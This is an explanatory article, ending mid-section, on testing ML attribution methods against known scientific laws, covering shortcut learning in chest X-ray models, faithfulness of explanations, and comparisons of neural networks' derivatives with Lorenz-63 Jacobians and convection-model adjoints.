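# Checking model explanations against known scientific laws

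## How a known law can test an explanation

Machine-learning models predict from patterns in examples, and a pattern can give the right answer even if it is unrelated to the process that produced that answer. Researchers developed explanation methods partly to detect such patterns. The most common kind, attribution, scores each input by how much it contributed to the model's output. In most applications nobody knows what the scores should be, but in parts of physics, chemistry and medicine, an equation, the anatomy of a disease or the order of events determines which inputs can matter. Such knowledge, when it is held independently of the model, is a domain law, and comparing the model's scores with it is a law check.

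*Mask of Truth* (Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues, 2025) used 93,203 chest X-rays to train and test neural networks that recognise five conditions, and blacked out parts of the images. For all five conditions, networks trained on whole images did better with the lungs removed than with only the lungs visible. Other networks, trained and tested only on images with the lungs removed, still detected pneumonia with an area under the curve of 0.74. This means they had a 74% chance of ranking a random patient with pneumonia above a random patient without it, compared with 50% for guessing. Because pneumonia is a disease of the lungs, these networks were almost certainly using a shortcut, an input pattern that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not part of the mechanism of interest.

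Ordinary testing would not reveal that a model relies on a coincidence in its data, because developers usually set aside a random share of the same data for the test, and the coincidence appears there too. Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez illustrated the problem with handwritten digits in *Right for the Right Reasons* (2017). They stamped a grey square into a corner of each image. The shade of the square encoded the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. Their network scored 99.6% on the training images and 55% on the test images. Without the squares, the scores were 98% and 96%. If the shade had also encoded the digit in the test images, the network would presumably have scored well on those too.

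Testing a model on data from elsewhere, such as another hospital, can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut fails there. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, imagine two models, one that detects a disease and one that detects how radiographers positioned the patient. If disease and posture go together in every population anyone can test, the two models will have identical predictions and test results. A sick patient positioned like the healthy ones would distinguish the models, but the thought experiment assumes that no such patient is ever found. The 2026 paper's concern comes from empirical work by DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021), who warned in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* that external testing alone may miss shortcuts that hold both inside and outside the original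 data.

Occasionally the label alone is enough to show that a model is predicting for the wrong reasons. Dartmouth Health describes models that could "predict" from knee X-rays whether patients abstained from beer or refried beans. Nothing about a knee should reveal this, so a model that does better than chance must be relying on irrelevant cues. Pneumonia does have visible signs on an X-ray, but a model can also predict it from irrelevant cues, so someone has to find out which inputs the model uses.

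### Four ways to score an input

Write $f(x)$ for a single number that the model puts out, such as tomorrow's temperature or the probability of a disease, and $x_1, \dots, x_d$ for its inputs. The simplest score is the *sensitivity*:

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

The gradient measures how fast a model's output changes when one input changes slightly and the others are held fixed. Meteorologists have long computed the same quantity for physics-based forecasts with an adjoint, a program derived from the model's equations that traces a forecast's sensitivity back to its starting state. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026) build on that equivalence in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*.

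Attributions answer a different question, namely how much each input contributed, and a contribution has to start from somewhere. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, define attribution relative to a baseline $x'$, a reference input that stands for the absence of evidence. For a photograph it might be a black image. *Input times gradient* has no explicit baseline:

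$$x_i \,\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

In a linear model this is the weight times the value, which is exactly what the input adds to the total; in other models it approximates the change from an all-zero input. *Integrated gradients* takes a baseline of the user's choosing:

$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

The integral collects the sensitivity all along a straight path from the baseline to the input, so the scores add up to the whole difference $f(x) - f(x')$. *Shapley-based attribution*, which practitioners mostly know through a family of approximations called SHAP, borrows a rule from game theory for sharing out a joint payoff:

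$$\sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\big[f_{S\cup\{i\}}(x) - f_S(x)\big]$$

Here $N$ is the set of all $d$ inputs, and $f_S$ is the output when the inputs in $S$ have their actual values and the rest have baseline values. One switches the inputs from baseline to actual values one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change in output that each input causes.

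Two small functions that Sundararajan and colleagues discuss show how far the four can differ. The first, $1 - \max(0, 1 - x)$, rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. The second, $\min(x_1, x_2)$, returns the smaller of two numbers. The baseline is zero throughout.

| Score | $1-\max(0,1-x)$ at $x=2$ | $\min(x_1,x_2)$ at $x_1=1,\ x_2=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 0 | 1 and 0 |
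| Input times gradient | 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| Shapley | 1 | ½ and ½ |

Every entry is correct for its own formula. On the flat stretch, a small change in the input doesn't change the output, although the input accounts for all of it. In the other function, the smaller number limits the output, but neither number can raise it alone. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one split over the other is "somewhat subjective".

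### What a law can exclude

Domain laws differ in how much freedom they leave a model. The least demanding law is that a certain input must not matter. Ross and colleagues write this law as a grid of zeros and ones, with a one wherever an expert has marked an input as irrelevant to that example. They require sensitivities near zero at the marked places, and they also penalised violations during training. The choice of formula hardly matters here, since an input that a function ignores scores zero on all four. But an input can also have zero sensitivity at a point when the function does use it. The flat function has zero sensitivity at 2, even though it depends only on its input. A faithful non-zero score therefore shows that the model uses the forbidden input, while a zero at one point is only weak evidence that it doesn't.

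A law can also state whether an input should raise or lower the output. Ross and colleagues cite a pneumonia triage model that Caruana and colleagues described in 2015. The model predicted a lower risk of readmission for patients with asthma, although asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. Hospitals had given those patients better care, and the outcomes in the data reflected the care as well as the disease. Checking the sign catches this error, but would miss a model that had the direction right and exaggerated the effect tenfold. The check applies directly to sensitivities, but attributions need more care because their sign also depends on the baseline. If a good model's predicted risk rises with blood pressure and the baseline is an average patient, blood pressure should have a negative attribution for a patient whose pressure is low.

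Sometimes experts know where the evidence must lie: in the lungs, say, or in the atoms of a molecule that bind to a protein. This amounts to declaring everything outside the region irrelevant at once. It excludes hospital labels and image borders, and is silent about shortcuts inside the region, so its strength depends on how tightly someone can draw the boundary. (A loose outline may exclude less than a sign does; the ranking is rough.)

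Causes precede effects, so a model that detects the onset of an infection at noon should not rely on an antibiotic that a nurse gave at 2 p.m. This time limit is more precise than the outline of a lung, provided the times in the record are right. The rule does not exclude misleading signals that come early, such as a test ordered because a doctor already suspected the infection.

When a system's equations are known, they fix the sign and size of the derivative of every output with respect to every input, and an analyst can compare a network's sensitivities with these derivatives entry by entry. A match rules out any wrong dependence that a small change in the inputs would reveal near the states compared. Higgs and colleagues caution that the test is exact only where the equations are exact; the adjoints of real weather models approximate an atmosphere whose full equations nobody has written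 down. Even a perfect match doesn't show how the network computes its outputs. Oh and Jin imagine two models that agree with nature on every possible input but differ inside, and the derivatives of two such models would also agree.

### What a failed check can mean

A law check can fail by showing high scores on inputs that the law excludes. An obvious possible cause is that the model makes correct predictions for the wrong reasons, using shortcuts or dependencies that the law rules out. Each of the other parts of the comparison can also be at fault.

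The attribution may be unfaithful, meaning that it misdescribes what the model computes. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) cites Adebayo and colleagues (2018) on a drastic case, in which a method's output stays the same after the network's weights are randomised. Such a method cannot be explaining that network. Subtler errors may affect Shapley scores, which require the model's output on mixtures of real and baseline values. Sundararajan and colleagues suspect that some mixtures are so unlike the training data that the scores pick up artefacts. They started from axioms because every empirical test they could think of failed to distinguish a misbehaving model from a misbehaving attribution method.

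A test can also fail because the reference doesn't match the explanation method. Higgs and colleagues trained a network to forecast a small chaotic system and used the system's equations to derive separate reference scores for each family of attribution formulas. The sizes of the attributions correlated at 0.86 to 0.99 with the reference built on the same formula, for all but one variant. With the same network but a reference built on a different formula, the correlation fell to between 0.19 and 0.33. An analyst who had only the derivative as a reference, and compared integrated gradients with it, would have recorded a bad failure even though only the choice of reference was wrong.

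The law may also be incomplete. One of the five conditions that Sourget and colleagues studied is effusion, fluid in the space around the lungs, which may show outside the mask depending on how the mask is drawn. A network that relies on that area is using evidence a radiologist would also use, so they had a radiology resident read the masked images as well. A correct model may also need an input that carries no information about the outcome by itself, because it cancels noise in another input (statisticians call this a suppressor variable). The asthma model's negative sign is accurate if the model's task is to forecast who will return to hospital under existing care. The law concerned the danger of the disease, so the sign becomes a problem when someone uses the forecast to decide who needs care.

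Like a failure, a pass can have several causes. The model may be relying on the right reasons. The attribution may have missed the shortcut, as sensitivity misses the only input of the flat function. The comparison may be too coarse to detect a fault. In the chaotic system, signs still agreed 65 to 76% of the time when Higgs and colleagues used the wrong reference. Or the law may not rule out the shortcut. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for finding shortcuts in medical images, lists chest drains as a documented proxy for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung. Drains treat the condition and sit in the chest about where the evidence should be, so a network that spots drains can pass a check on location.

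### Faithfulness and plausibility

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish two easily confused qualities of an explanation. An explanation is plausible if it convinces people and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. To illustrate the difference, they describe an invented system that highlights random content words when the model is correct and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would make better decisions with this system because the sensible-looking highlights appear with correct answers, even though the highlights are unrelated to the model's reasoning.

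Jacovi and Goldberg therefore conclude that nobody should measure faithfulness with human judgement or human-made labels, since both reflect expectations about what the model *should* do. A domain law is also such an expectation. It is better supported than a reader's hunch, but agreement with it is still a form of plausibility, and a law check cannot establish that the attribution it relies on is faithful. Evidence of faithfulness has to come from elsewhere, and it can be stronger or weaker. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that a model's decision process is not directly observable, so researchers use proxies that rest on different assumptions.

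Even a perfectly faithful explanation would not show whether the features a model uses are spurious. The Covid-19 networks that DeGrave and colleagues studied relied partly on laterality markers, the letters on a radiograph that show left and right. Oh and Jin point out that the heatmaps displayed this accurately, in the same way as they displayed cloudy patches in the lung. Nothing in the heatmaps identified the markers as spurious. Recognizing this required knowing where the images came from and what radiologists look for. A scientific law contributes the same kind of outside knowledge.

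### Clever Hans and the second test

A model that gives right answers for the wrong reasons is usually compared to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to understand spoken questions. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) recounts that careful examination showed he was reading the questioners' faces, and he failed when he could not see them. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) found that an accurate image classifier drew its evidence for "horse" mostly from the lower left corner of the picture, where about a fifth of the horse photographs carried a source tag. The tag had gone unnoticed in the collection of 9,963 images.

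The companion phrase, "right for the right reasons", comes from another line of work. Hydrologists had complained for years about models that gave right answers for wrong reasons, fitting a river's flow while misrepresenting its catchment. In 2017, Ross and colleagues defined a machine learning model as right for the right reasons if its implicit rules generalise well and also conform to what domain experts know. *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons by interacting with their explanations* (Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues, 2020) added "scientific" to the phrase.

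Attribution scores had pointed to the tag, and the photographs showed how often it appeared with horses. For both Hans and the classifier, the suspicion was confirmed by an intervention, a deliberate change made to see whether the response changes as predicted. In Hans's case, somebody hid the questioner's face. Lapuschkin and colleagues cut the tag out of horse pictures, which weakened the classifier's decision considerably but left a second network's decision virtually unchanged. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier switched from "car" to "horse".

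Boge and Mosig (2025), in *Put it to the Test*, suggest choosing such tests by looking for evidence that one explanation predicts and its rival predicts will be absent. For example, Robert Brown saw pollen grains moving in water, which vital forces could explain until he found that inanimate matter moved the same way. By this criterion, no single follow-up test settles every question about a failed law check. Changing the suspect input distinguishes a real dependence from an unfaithful attribution, since the output should change only if the model uses that input. This test needs a control, because a model may react to an edited image simply because it looks unusual. DeGrave and colleagues found that swapping laterality markers between images changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size.

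Intervention can't show whether a model is relying on the wrong reasons or the law is incomplete, though, because the model uses the input in both cases. New data can distinguish the two if they come from a setting where the suspected coincidence doesn't hold. The Covid-19 networks lost about half their performance at other hospitals, as would be expected if they relied on a shortcut rather than a sign of disease. If the comparison was mismatched, researchers only need to recompute the scores with the formula that fits the law. To test the methods themselves, researchers can build a shortcut into the training data, confirm that the model has learned it, and see whether the check finds it.

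### How much a verdict is worth

Planted answers also make it possible to put numbers on a check. Its detection rate is the share of wrong-reason models that fail it, and its false-alarm rate is the share of right-reason models that fail it. Neither is the figure a user wants, which is the chance that a model has wrong reasons given that it has just failed. Bayes' theorem, which Grosso, Winterhalder and colleagues (2026), in *VERaiPHY*, set out for physicists who validate machine learning, connects them:

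$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{fail}) = \frac{P(\text{fail} \mid \text{wrong})\,P(\text{wrong})}{P(\text{fail})}$$

In an invented example, 20% of 1,000 models have wrong reasons, and the check has a 70% detection rate and a 20% false-alarm rate. Then 140 of the 200 wrong-reason models fail, and so do 160 of the 800 right-reason models. A failure therefore raises the probability of wrong reasons from 20% to 47% (140 of 300), but the model is still slightly more likely to have right reasons. Among the 700 models that pass, 60 have wrong reasons, about 9%. Mistaking the 20% false-alarm rate for the chance that a failed model has right reasons would badly understate that chance, which is 53%. Grosso and colleagues warn of the same mistake with p-values, which are not the probability that a hypothesis is true.

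The share of models that have wrong reasons matters as much as the quality of the check. A model that fails the check has a 16% chance of having wrong reasons if 5% of all models do, and a 78% chance if half do.

Failing a second test as well is much stronger evidence of wrong reasons if the two tests' errors are independent. Suppose an intervention detects 90% of models with wrong reasons and gives a false alarm on 5% of the others. Of the 300 models that failed the law check, 140 have wrong reasons and 160 do not. The intervention flags 126 of the 140 and 8 of the 160, so a model that fails both tests has a 94% probability of having wrong reasons. If the second test instead makes the same errors as the first, for instance because it uses the same unfaithful attribution method, the same 300 models fail again and the probability stays at 47%.

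Real law checks rarely come with any of these rates. Estimating a detection rate requires models whose reasons are known to be wrong, while estimating a false-alarm rate requires models whose reasons are known to be right, which are harder to find.

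## Chaotic and convecting systems whose equations are known

Researchers have applied the strictest law check, which compares explanations with derivatives taken from known equations, to two closely related systems. The first is Lorenz-63, a set of three equations that Edward Lorenz published in 1963 as a drastically simplified model of a fluid heated from below. The second is a full simulation of such a fluid.

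### A derivative worked out by hand

Lorenz's equations are

$$\frac{dx}{dt}=\sigma(y-x),\qquad \frac{dy}{dt}=x(\rho-z)-y,\qquad \frac{dz}{dt}=xy-\beta z$$

Roughly, $x$ is how fast the fluid turns over, $y$ is the temperature difference between rising and sinking fluid, and $z$ is how far the vertical temperature profile departs from a straight line. With the usual values $\sigma=10$, $\rho=28$ and $\beta=8/3$ the system is chaotic, so two almost identical states eventually follow quite different paths.

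Differentiating each right-hand side with respect to each variable gives a table called the Jacobian, with a row for each equation and a column for each variable. Here it is in general and at the state $(1, 2, 20)$:

$$J=\begin{pmatrix}-\sigma&\sigma&0\\ \rho-z&-1&-x\\ y&x&-\beta\end{pmatrix},\qquad J(1,2,20)=\begin{pmatrix}-10&10&0\\ 8&-1&-1\\ 2&1&-2.67\end{pmatrix}$$

The 8 in the second row means that raising $x$ makes $y$ grow faster. At $(1,2,20)$ the rate $dy/dt$ is $1\times 8-2=6$, and if $x$ rises to 1.1 the rate becomes 6.8. A network with −8 in that place would give 5.2. A network could plausibly make this mistake because the entry is $28-z$, which is negative whenever $z$ exceeds 28. It might learn the relation correctly from states with high $z$ and wrongly apply it to states with low $z$. The equations give the right sign for every state, so they can catch this error, which a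 fixed list of permitted signs could not.

The matrix above describes rates of change at an instant. The network that Higgs and colleagues trained does something else: it takes a state and returns the state 0.25 time units later. The correct derivative for that task is the change in the later state per unit change in the earlier one, and it has to be built up along the path between them. The simulation advances in steps of 0.01. Over one step, a small change in the state is multiplied by approximately

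$$I+0.01\,J=\begin{pmatrix}0.90&0.10&0\\ 0.08&0.99&-0.01\\ 0.02&0.01&0.97\end{pmatrix}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. (The simulation's own stepping scheme adds small corrections.) Multiplying 25 such matrices, each evaluated at the state the system has reached by then, gives the derivative over the whole interval. Meteorologists call this the tangent-linear model, and the adjoint is its transpose.

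The two kinds of derivative can disagree even in sign. The top-left entry is −10 in the instantaneous matrix because raising $x$ lowers its rate of change, but it is 0.90 after one step because a higher $x$ now still means a higher $x$ a moment later. The zero in the top row also becomes −0.001 after two steps, because changing $z$ changes $y$, which then changes $x$. An analyst who compared the network with the instantaneous matrix would therefore report errors in a perfect network.

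### Matching the reference to the method

Geoscientists first built references of this kind for invented systems. In *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021) generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature, each with 458 grid points. They trained a network to predict a sum of 458 curves, one for each point. Each term in the sum was that point's contribution, so the correct attributions were known in advance. The network explained slightly more than 99% of the variance in the output. On average, input times gradient and integrated gradients correlated at about 0.8 with the true contributions, while the plain gradient, which measures sensitivity rather than contribution, correlated at almost zero.

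*Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods* (Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff, 2022) used pictures of circular and square frames as a second benchmark. A network identified which shape covered more area with about 99% accuracy. Every pixel in a circle must count towards "circles" and every pixel in a square against it, so the benchmark exposes explanation methods that lose the sign of a contribution.

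Both benchmarks tested explanation methods and assumed that the network had learned the known function. Mamalakis and colleagues argued that this function is a fair reference only if the network approximates it almost perfectly, so they generated far more data than a climate scientist would normally have, and accepted that small discrepancies would remain. But if an accurate network can still have the wrong dependencies, a correlation of 0.8 doesn't show whether the remaining error comes from the method or the network. Their first benchmark was also a sum of separate effects, so it contained no interactions between inputs, whereas the Lorenz equations contain them in the products $xz$ and $xy$.

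Higgs and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers on part of a simulated run of 200,000 steps. Its forecasts explained 99.99% of the variance ($R^2=0.9999$) in the held-out part. They then scored the network's inputs with seven methods. To get reference scores that didn't depend on the network, they used the formulas behind the methods but replaced the network's derivative with the one from the equations.

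| What the score measures | Methods | Physical reference |
|---|---|---|
| Local sensitivity | Gradient | Derivative over the lead time |
| Contribution, with a baseline built into the method | Input times gradient; three versions of layer-wise relevance propagation | The same derivative times the input |
| Contribution, with a baseline the user chooses | Integrated gradients; Shapley values | The derivative averaged along a path from the baseline, times the distance |

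Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output back through the network and divides it at each neuron among the neurons that fed it.

The team sampled 500 states and, at each one, compared the method's scores with the reference values for all nine input-output pairs. They used four measures of agreement. The first was the share of scores with the right sign, leaving out the smallest quarter of the reference values, where the sign is mostly numerical noise. The second was how often the method and the reference ranked the same input as most influential, which would happen a third of the time by chance. The third was how closely their rankings of all three inputs agreed, and the fourth was the correlation between the sizes of their scores over the whole sample.

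Each family of methods agreed best with its own reference, and the correlation of sizes collapsed, as the previous section described, when the reference was mismatched. Agreement in sign depended much less on the reference, at 90 to 100% for matched pairs and 65 to 76% for mismatched ones. Higgs and colleagues explain the agreement for mismatched pairs by noting that the equations fix the sign of each derivative and that all three references contain that derivative. This can explain only part of the agreement, since multiplying a derivative by a negative input reverses its sign, and $x$ is negative about half the time. Guessing would also get half the signs right, so 65% is not far above chance.

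One version of relevance propagation, which discards all negative contributions, did badly even against its own reference. Its scores correlated at 0.68 with those of input times gradient, compared with 0.95 for the other two versions. Discarding negative contributions leaves out half of the explanation in a physical system, where opposing influences balance, though it makes some sense when the aim is to find evidence for "cat" in a photograph. An analyst who had used only this method would have blamed the network for a fault in the explanation. The choice of baseline also matters. When Higgs and colleagues moved the baseline for integrated gradients from the average state to an extreme one, the map of important inputs changed markedly, although the network and the method were the same.

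This network passed fairly well when the references were matched. The study shows how to avoid several kinds of false alarm, but it tested only one network, and a competent one, so it cannot show how often the check would catch a bad network.

### Why the best forecasts had the worst derivatives

A plot of the states that the Lorenz system visits looks like a butterfly. The state circles in one wing for a while, then crosses a narrow corridor in the middle and circles in the other. Small differences between two starting states mostly stay small over 0.25 time units within a wing, but in the corridor a small difference can determine which wing the system enters next.

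Higgs and colleagues found that the network's derivatives were more accurate where its forecasts were less accurate. They measured how unevenly the true derivative stretches small changes by taking the ratio of its strongest to its weakest stretching. This ratio is high in the corridor and low in the calm parts of the wings. As it rose, forecasts got somewhat worse (a rank correlation of 0.23 with forecast error), but the explanations from six of the seven methods came closer to their matched references (rank correlations between −0.46 and −0.80 with the mismatch).

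Their interpretation is that errors do not grow in calm regions, so many different sets of derivatives lead to nearly the same forecast, and training does little to favor the right one. A low error there is therefore weak evidence about what the network has learned. In the corridor, a network that has learned the wrong effects of $x$ and $y$ on the outcome will send the state into the wrong wing and incur a large penalty.

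Part of the pattern may come from the measurement, which compared the directions of two matrices and ignored their size. If the network's derivatives are off by about the same amount everywhere, the error will change the direction of a small matrix more than that of a large one, and the true derivatives tend to be smaller in calm regions. The pattern could then appear even if training did not favour the corridor. The practical conclusion would be the same, since the relative error is still largest where forecasts are best.

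A function can have nearly the right values and still have the wrong slopes. Adding $0.01\sin(1000x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01, which a forecaster would hardly notice, but changes its slope by as much as 10. Training on values alone does not penalise the error in slope. The networks in these studies are not this jagged, but their training does not rule out smaller errors of the same kind.

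A second Lorenz experiment produced a much clearer failure. In *Watch your neighbors*, Ko, Giraldo and Lee (2026) trained networks to predict the instantaneous rates, so the matrix worked out by hand above is the right reference for the networks' Jacobians. They added noise to the training data to imitate real measurements. At a noise level of 10%, ordinary training gave moderately accurate rates over most of the butterfly, but the Jacobians were "completely erroneous". The Jacobians were much better when the network was also trained to reproduce how clusters of neighbouring states spread out or contract. Because the rates were only moderately accurate, this experiment is weaker evidence that excellent forecasters can have wrong Jacobians, but it is still relevant to most scientists, whose data are noisy.

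### Four networks and one convecting fluid

Three variables are few enough to inspect one by one. *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models* (Chen, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) extends the comparison to Rayleigh–Bénard convection, the motion of a fluid between a hot lower plate and a cold upper one. Warm plumes rise and cool ones sink, forming rotating cells. The team simulated a two-dimensional slice of this flow on a grid of 128 by 64 points. Each point has a temperature and two velocity components, so a single state consists of 24,576 numbers.

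The target quantity was the average temperature in a small box two time units, or 20 forecast steps, ahead. Finding how it depends on the starting state by brute force would require changing each of the state's 24,576 numbers in turn and rerunning the simulation each time. An adjoint computes all 24,576 sensitivities in a single backward run. It starts from the target and works back through the time steps, multiplying one list of sensitivities by the transpose of each step's matrix.

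Chen and colleagues used an adjoint generator that Skene and Burns (2025) describe in *Fast automated adjoints for spectral PDE solvers*. One can derive an adjoint from the continuous equations and then discretize it, or discretize the equations first and differentiate the resulting program. Skene and Burns do the second, which gives the exact gradient of the simulation. This is useful for checking networks against a known law because the networks learn from the same simulation's output, so any disagreement with the adjoint cannot be due to a difference between two physical models.

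Four types of network learned from the same 50 simulated trajectories, with the same loss function and training schedule. The Fourier neural operator (FNO) and its adaptive variant (AFNO) combine information from across the fluid by breaking the fields down into waves. The Swin Transformer relates points within small windows, which shift from layer to layer. IFactFormer-RB relates points along one axis of the grid at a time. Each network predicts one step ahead, then uses that prediction as its next input.

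All four networks forecast 20 further trajectories well. After 100 steps, their average relative error was still below about 0.12, and IFactFormer-RB's was below 0.06. Their sensitivities differed far more. Chen and colleagues compared these with the adjoint using cosine similarity and relative error. Cosine similarity measures whether two patterns match regardless of strength, with 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. Relative error also counts differences in strength, and a map with zero sensitivity everywhere would score exactly 1.

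| Network | Rank in forecasting the full fields | Mean cosine similarity to the adjoint | Mean relative error of the sensitivities |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.8 | about 0.6 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | about 0.3 | about 2 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 0.5 | about 1.4 |
| FNO | 4 | about 0.3 | about 2 |

By the second measure, three of the four networks did worse on average than a blank map.

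Over the 20 steps, the Swin Transformer's forecasts were nearly as accurate as those of the best network, but its sensitivities were no better than those of the worst forecaster. In the example trajectory that Chen and colleagues show, the adjoint sensitivities form a continuous band along the edge of a plume that later drifts into the target box. The Swin Transformer's sensitivities instead form a patchwork of positive and negative spots, too strong near the box and almost absent along much of the plume's path.

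Chen and colleagues trace the mismatch to the training objective, which rewards correct states and constrains the derivatives only indirectly. For example, suppose two neighbouring grid points have temperatures $a$ and $b$ that are equal in every training state, and that the target depends on their average. A network that computes $5a-4b$ will be right every time, because both expressions equal $a$ whenever $a=b$. Its sensitivities are 5 and −4, but the correct ones are ½ and ½. The cosine similarity is 0.11 and the relative error is 9, even though the forecast error is zero. Neighbouring points in a real fluid have nearly the same temperature, so training data contain little information about what would happen if they differed. One would expect a network that had learned such a combination to produce exaggerated patches of opposite sign.

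It is unknown whether this happened in the Swin Transformer. Chen and colleagues suspect that its shifting windows break up the derivative, but they call this a hypothesis because they did not vary the design while holding everything else fixed. The rankings by forecast and by sensitivity differ only because of this network. Still, the gap is too large to be a quirk of one target, and the team found the same gap with other target boxes and longer lead times.

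The Nusselt number, a conventional physical statistic that measures how much heat the fluid carries from the lower plate to the upper one, gave some warning. The Swin Transformer's error on it grew steadily and eventually exceeded AFNO's, although AFNO was worse at forecasting the full fields. But the Nusselt number is a single value for the whole fluid, so it cannot show which parts of the starting state a network uses wrongly.

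### Changing the starting state

A derivative describes infinitely small changes, so the poor scores might not apply to changes of realistic size. The gradient might also be a poor guide to what the network does. Chen and colleagues addressed both concerns by applying a set of finite changes to the starting state and running the altered states through the simulation and each network.

In the simulation, the adjoint predicted the response well for all but the largest changes, so it was a valid reference for changes of realistic size. Each network's gradient closely predicted how that network's own forecast would respond, so the gradients were faithful. The remaining mismatch between the gradients and the adjoint therefore reflected a difference between how the networks and the fluid responded. IFactFormer-RB came closest to the fluid, followed by AFNO, FNO and the Swin Transformer.

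This makes it one of the cleanest failed checks available. An unfaithful attribution is ruled out, because the gradients agree with the networks' behaviour. The reference is not mismatched, since the adjoint differentiates the same quantity, with respect to the same variables, in the simulation that produced the data. Nor can the law be incomplete when it is the full program that generated every example. The networks must have learned dependencies that the equations exclude, and by the definition used here that counts as having wrong reasons. (The same paper also examines an El Niño model that has no adjoint to compare with.)

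The boundary between passing and failing is less clear. Even IFactFormer-RB's sensitivities were off by about 60% of the size of the true ones. Nobody has proposed a cosine similarity below which a network should count as wrong, and without a threshold the check has neither a detection rate nor a false-alarm rate. A sensible threshold would presumably depend on how the network will be used.

### Whether a wrong derivative is a shortcut, and whether it does harm

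A wrong derivative need not come from a shortcut. The network that computes $5a-4b$ does have something like a shortcut, because it relies on a coincidence in its data and would fail as soon as $a$ and $b$ diverged. The function with the added ripple has the wrong slope because of meaningless fine structure, and its forecasts would be just as good on any other data. Both compare poorly with an adjoint. Distinguishing them would require testing on states where the usual relations between inputs break down, such as a fluid heated much more strongly. Chen and colleagues trained and tested under the same physical conditions, so their results do not show that the networks with poor sensitivities would forecast worse elsewhere.

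Evidence of harm is better in other uses. Weather forecasters estimate uncertainty by running a model from many slightly different starting states, and the intervention on the convecting fluid shows that a network with wrong derivatives will spread those states out incorrectly. Engineers also run models in reverse to infer an unknown cause from its observed effects. They start with a guess and use the model's derivatives to improve it, so wrong derivatives send the search in the wrong direction. Behroozi, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity-Constrained Neural Operators for Data-Efficient Forward and Inverse Modeling*, trained networks to match a simulation's derivatives as well as its states. Forecasts improved, but the gains were larger in reverse problems. This fits the idea that ordinary training leaves errors that mostly don't show up in forecasts, although the extra training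 signal could have helped in other ways.

A model with low test error can also go wrong in long simulations. Park, Yang and Chandramoorthy (2024), in *When are dynamical systems learned from time series data statistically accurate?*, trained a network on 10,000 points from the Lorenz system. Its average error on 8,000 test points was below 5%, but when they let it run freely, it traced a path unlike almost any path of the real system. A second network, trained on the Jacobian as well as the values, was about as accurate on the values and reproduced the butterfly shape of the Lorenz attractor.

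Park and colleagues summarised the difference with Lyapunov exponents, the long-run rates at which small differences grow or shrink. *Second-order consistency for learning chaotic dynamics via randomized Jacobian matching* (2026) gives the Lorenz system's three exponents as about 0.904, −0.002 and −14.57. The hand-worked matrix provides a check on these values, because its diagonal entries, −10, −1 and −2.67, are the same at every state. They add up to −13.67, so the exponents must have the same sum, and they do. The network trained only on values got the growth rate about right but the rate of shrinking badly wrong, so a forecaster who looked only at how quickly predictions diverge would not have noticed the error. Its three exponents together missed the true ones by 9.7, compared with 0.01 for the network trained on the Jacobian.

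However, a network can match both the values and the derivatives of a system and still get its long-run statistics wrong. Park and colleagues found this when they repeated the experiment on the "plucked tent map", a simple artificial system whose long-run statistics can change greatly when its rule changes slightly.

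## Weather and climate models compared with physics-based sensitivities

In the convection experiment, the adjoint came from the same program that generated the training data. No such reference exists for real weather. Neural weather models mostly learn from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) makes by combining observations with a physical model. The adjoints available for comparison come from other physical models, which use different variables, grids, starting data and approximations of the atmosphere.

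A disagreement between a network and such an adjoint therefore has more possible causes. The network may have learned a dependence that the atmosphere does not have. The physical model may be wrong, or may leave out a process that the network has learned. As Chen and colleagues point out, the two derivatives may also describe slightly different quantities. An analyst can't treat every number in the reference as correct, but some of its broad features are well established. Disturbances travel with winds and waves, so the causes of a storm mostly lie upstream, and they lie further upstream for longer forecasts. Agreement is also still some evidence that a sensitivity is correct, because two models built in such different ways are unlikely to make the same accidental error.

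### How an adjoint traces a storm to its causes

Suppose a forecaster wants to know which features of today's weather will determine the strength of the wind over the Bay of Biscay in 36 hours. The target has to be a single number $K$, such as the average kinetic energy of the wind at the $N$ grid points in the bay. The derivative of $K$ with respect to the final winds is easy to write down: for an eastward wind $u_i$ it is $u_i/N$. The adjoint then carries this derivative back step by step, as it did for the convecting fluid. With six steps of six hours each, the calculation is

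$$\frac{\partial K}{\partial X_0}=M_1^{T}M_2^{T}\cdots M_6^{T}\,\frac{\partial K}{\partial X_6}$$

where $X_0$ is the starting state, $X_6$ the final state and $M_k$ the Jacobian of step $k$. (Physical models take much shorter steps.)

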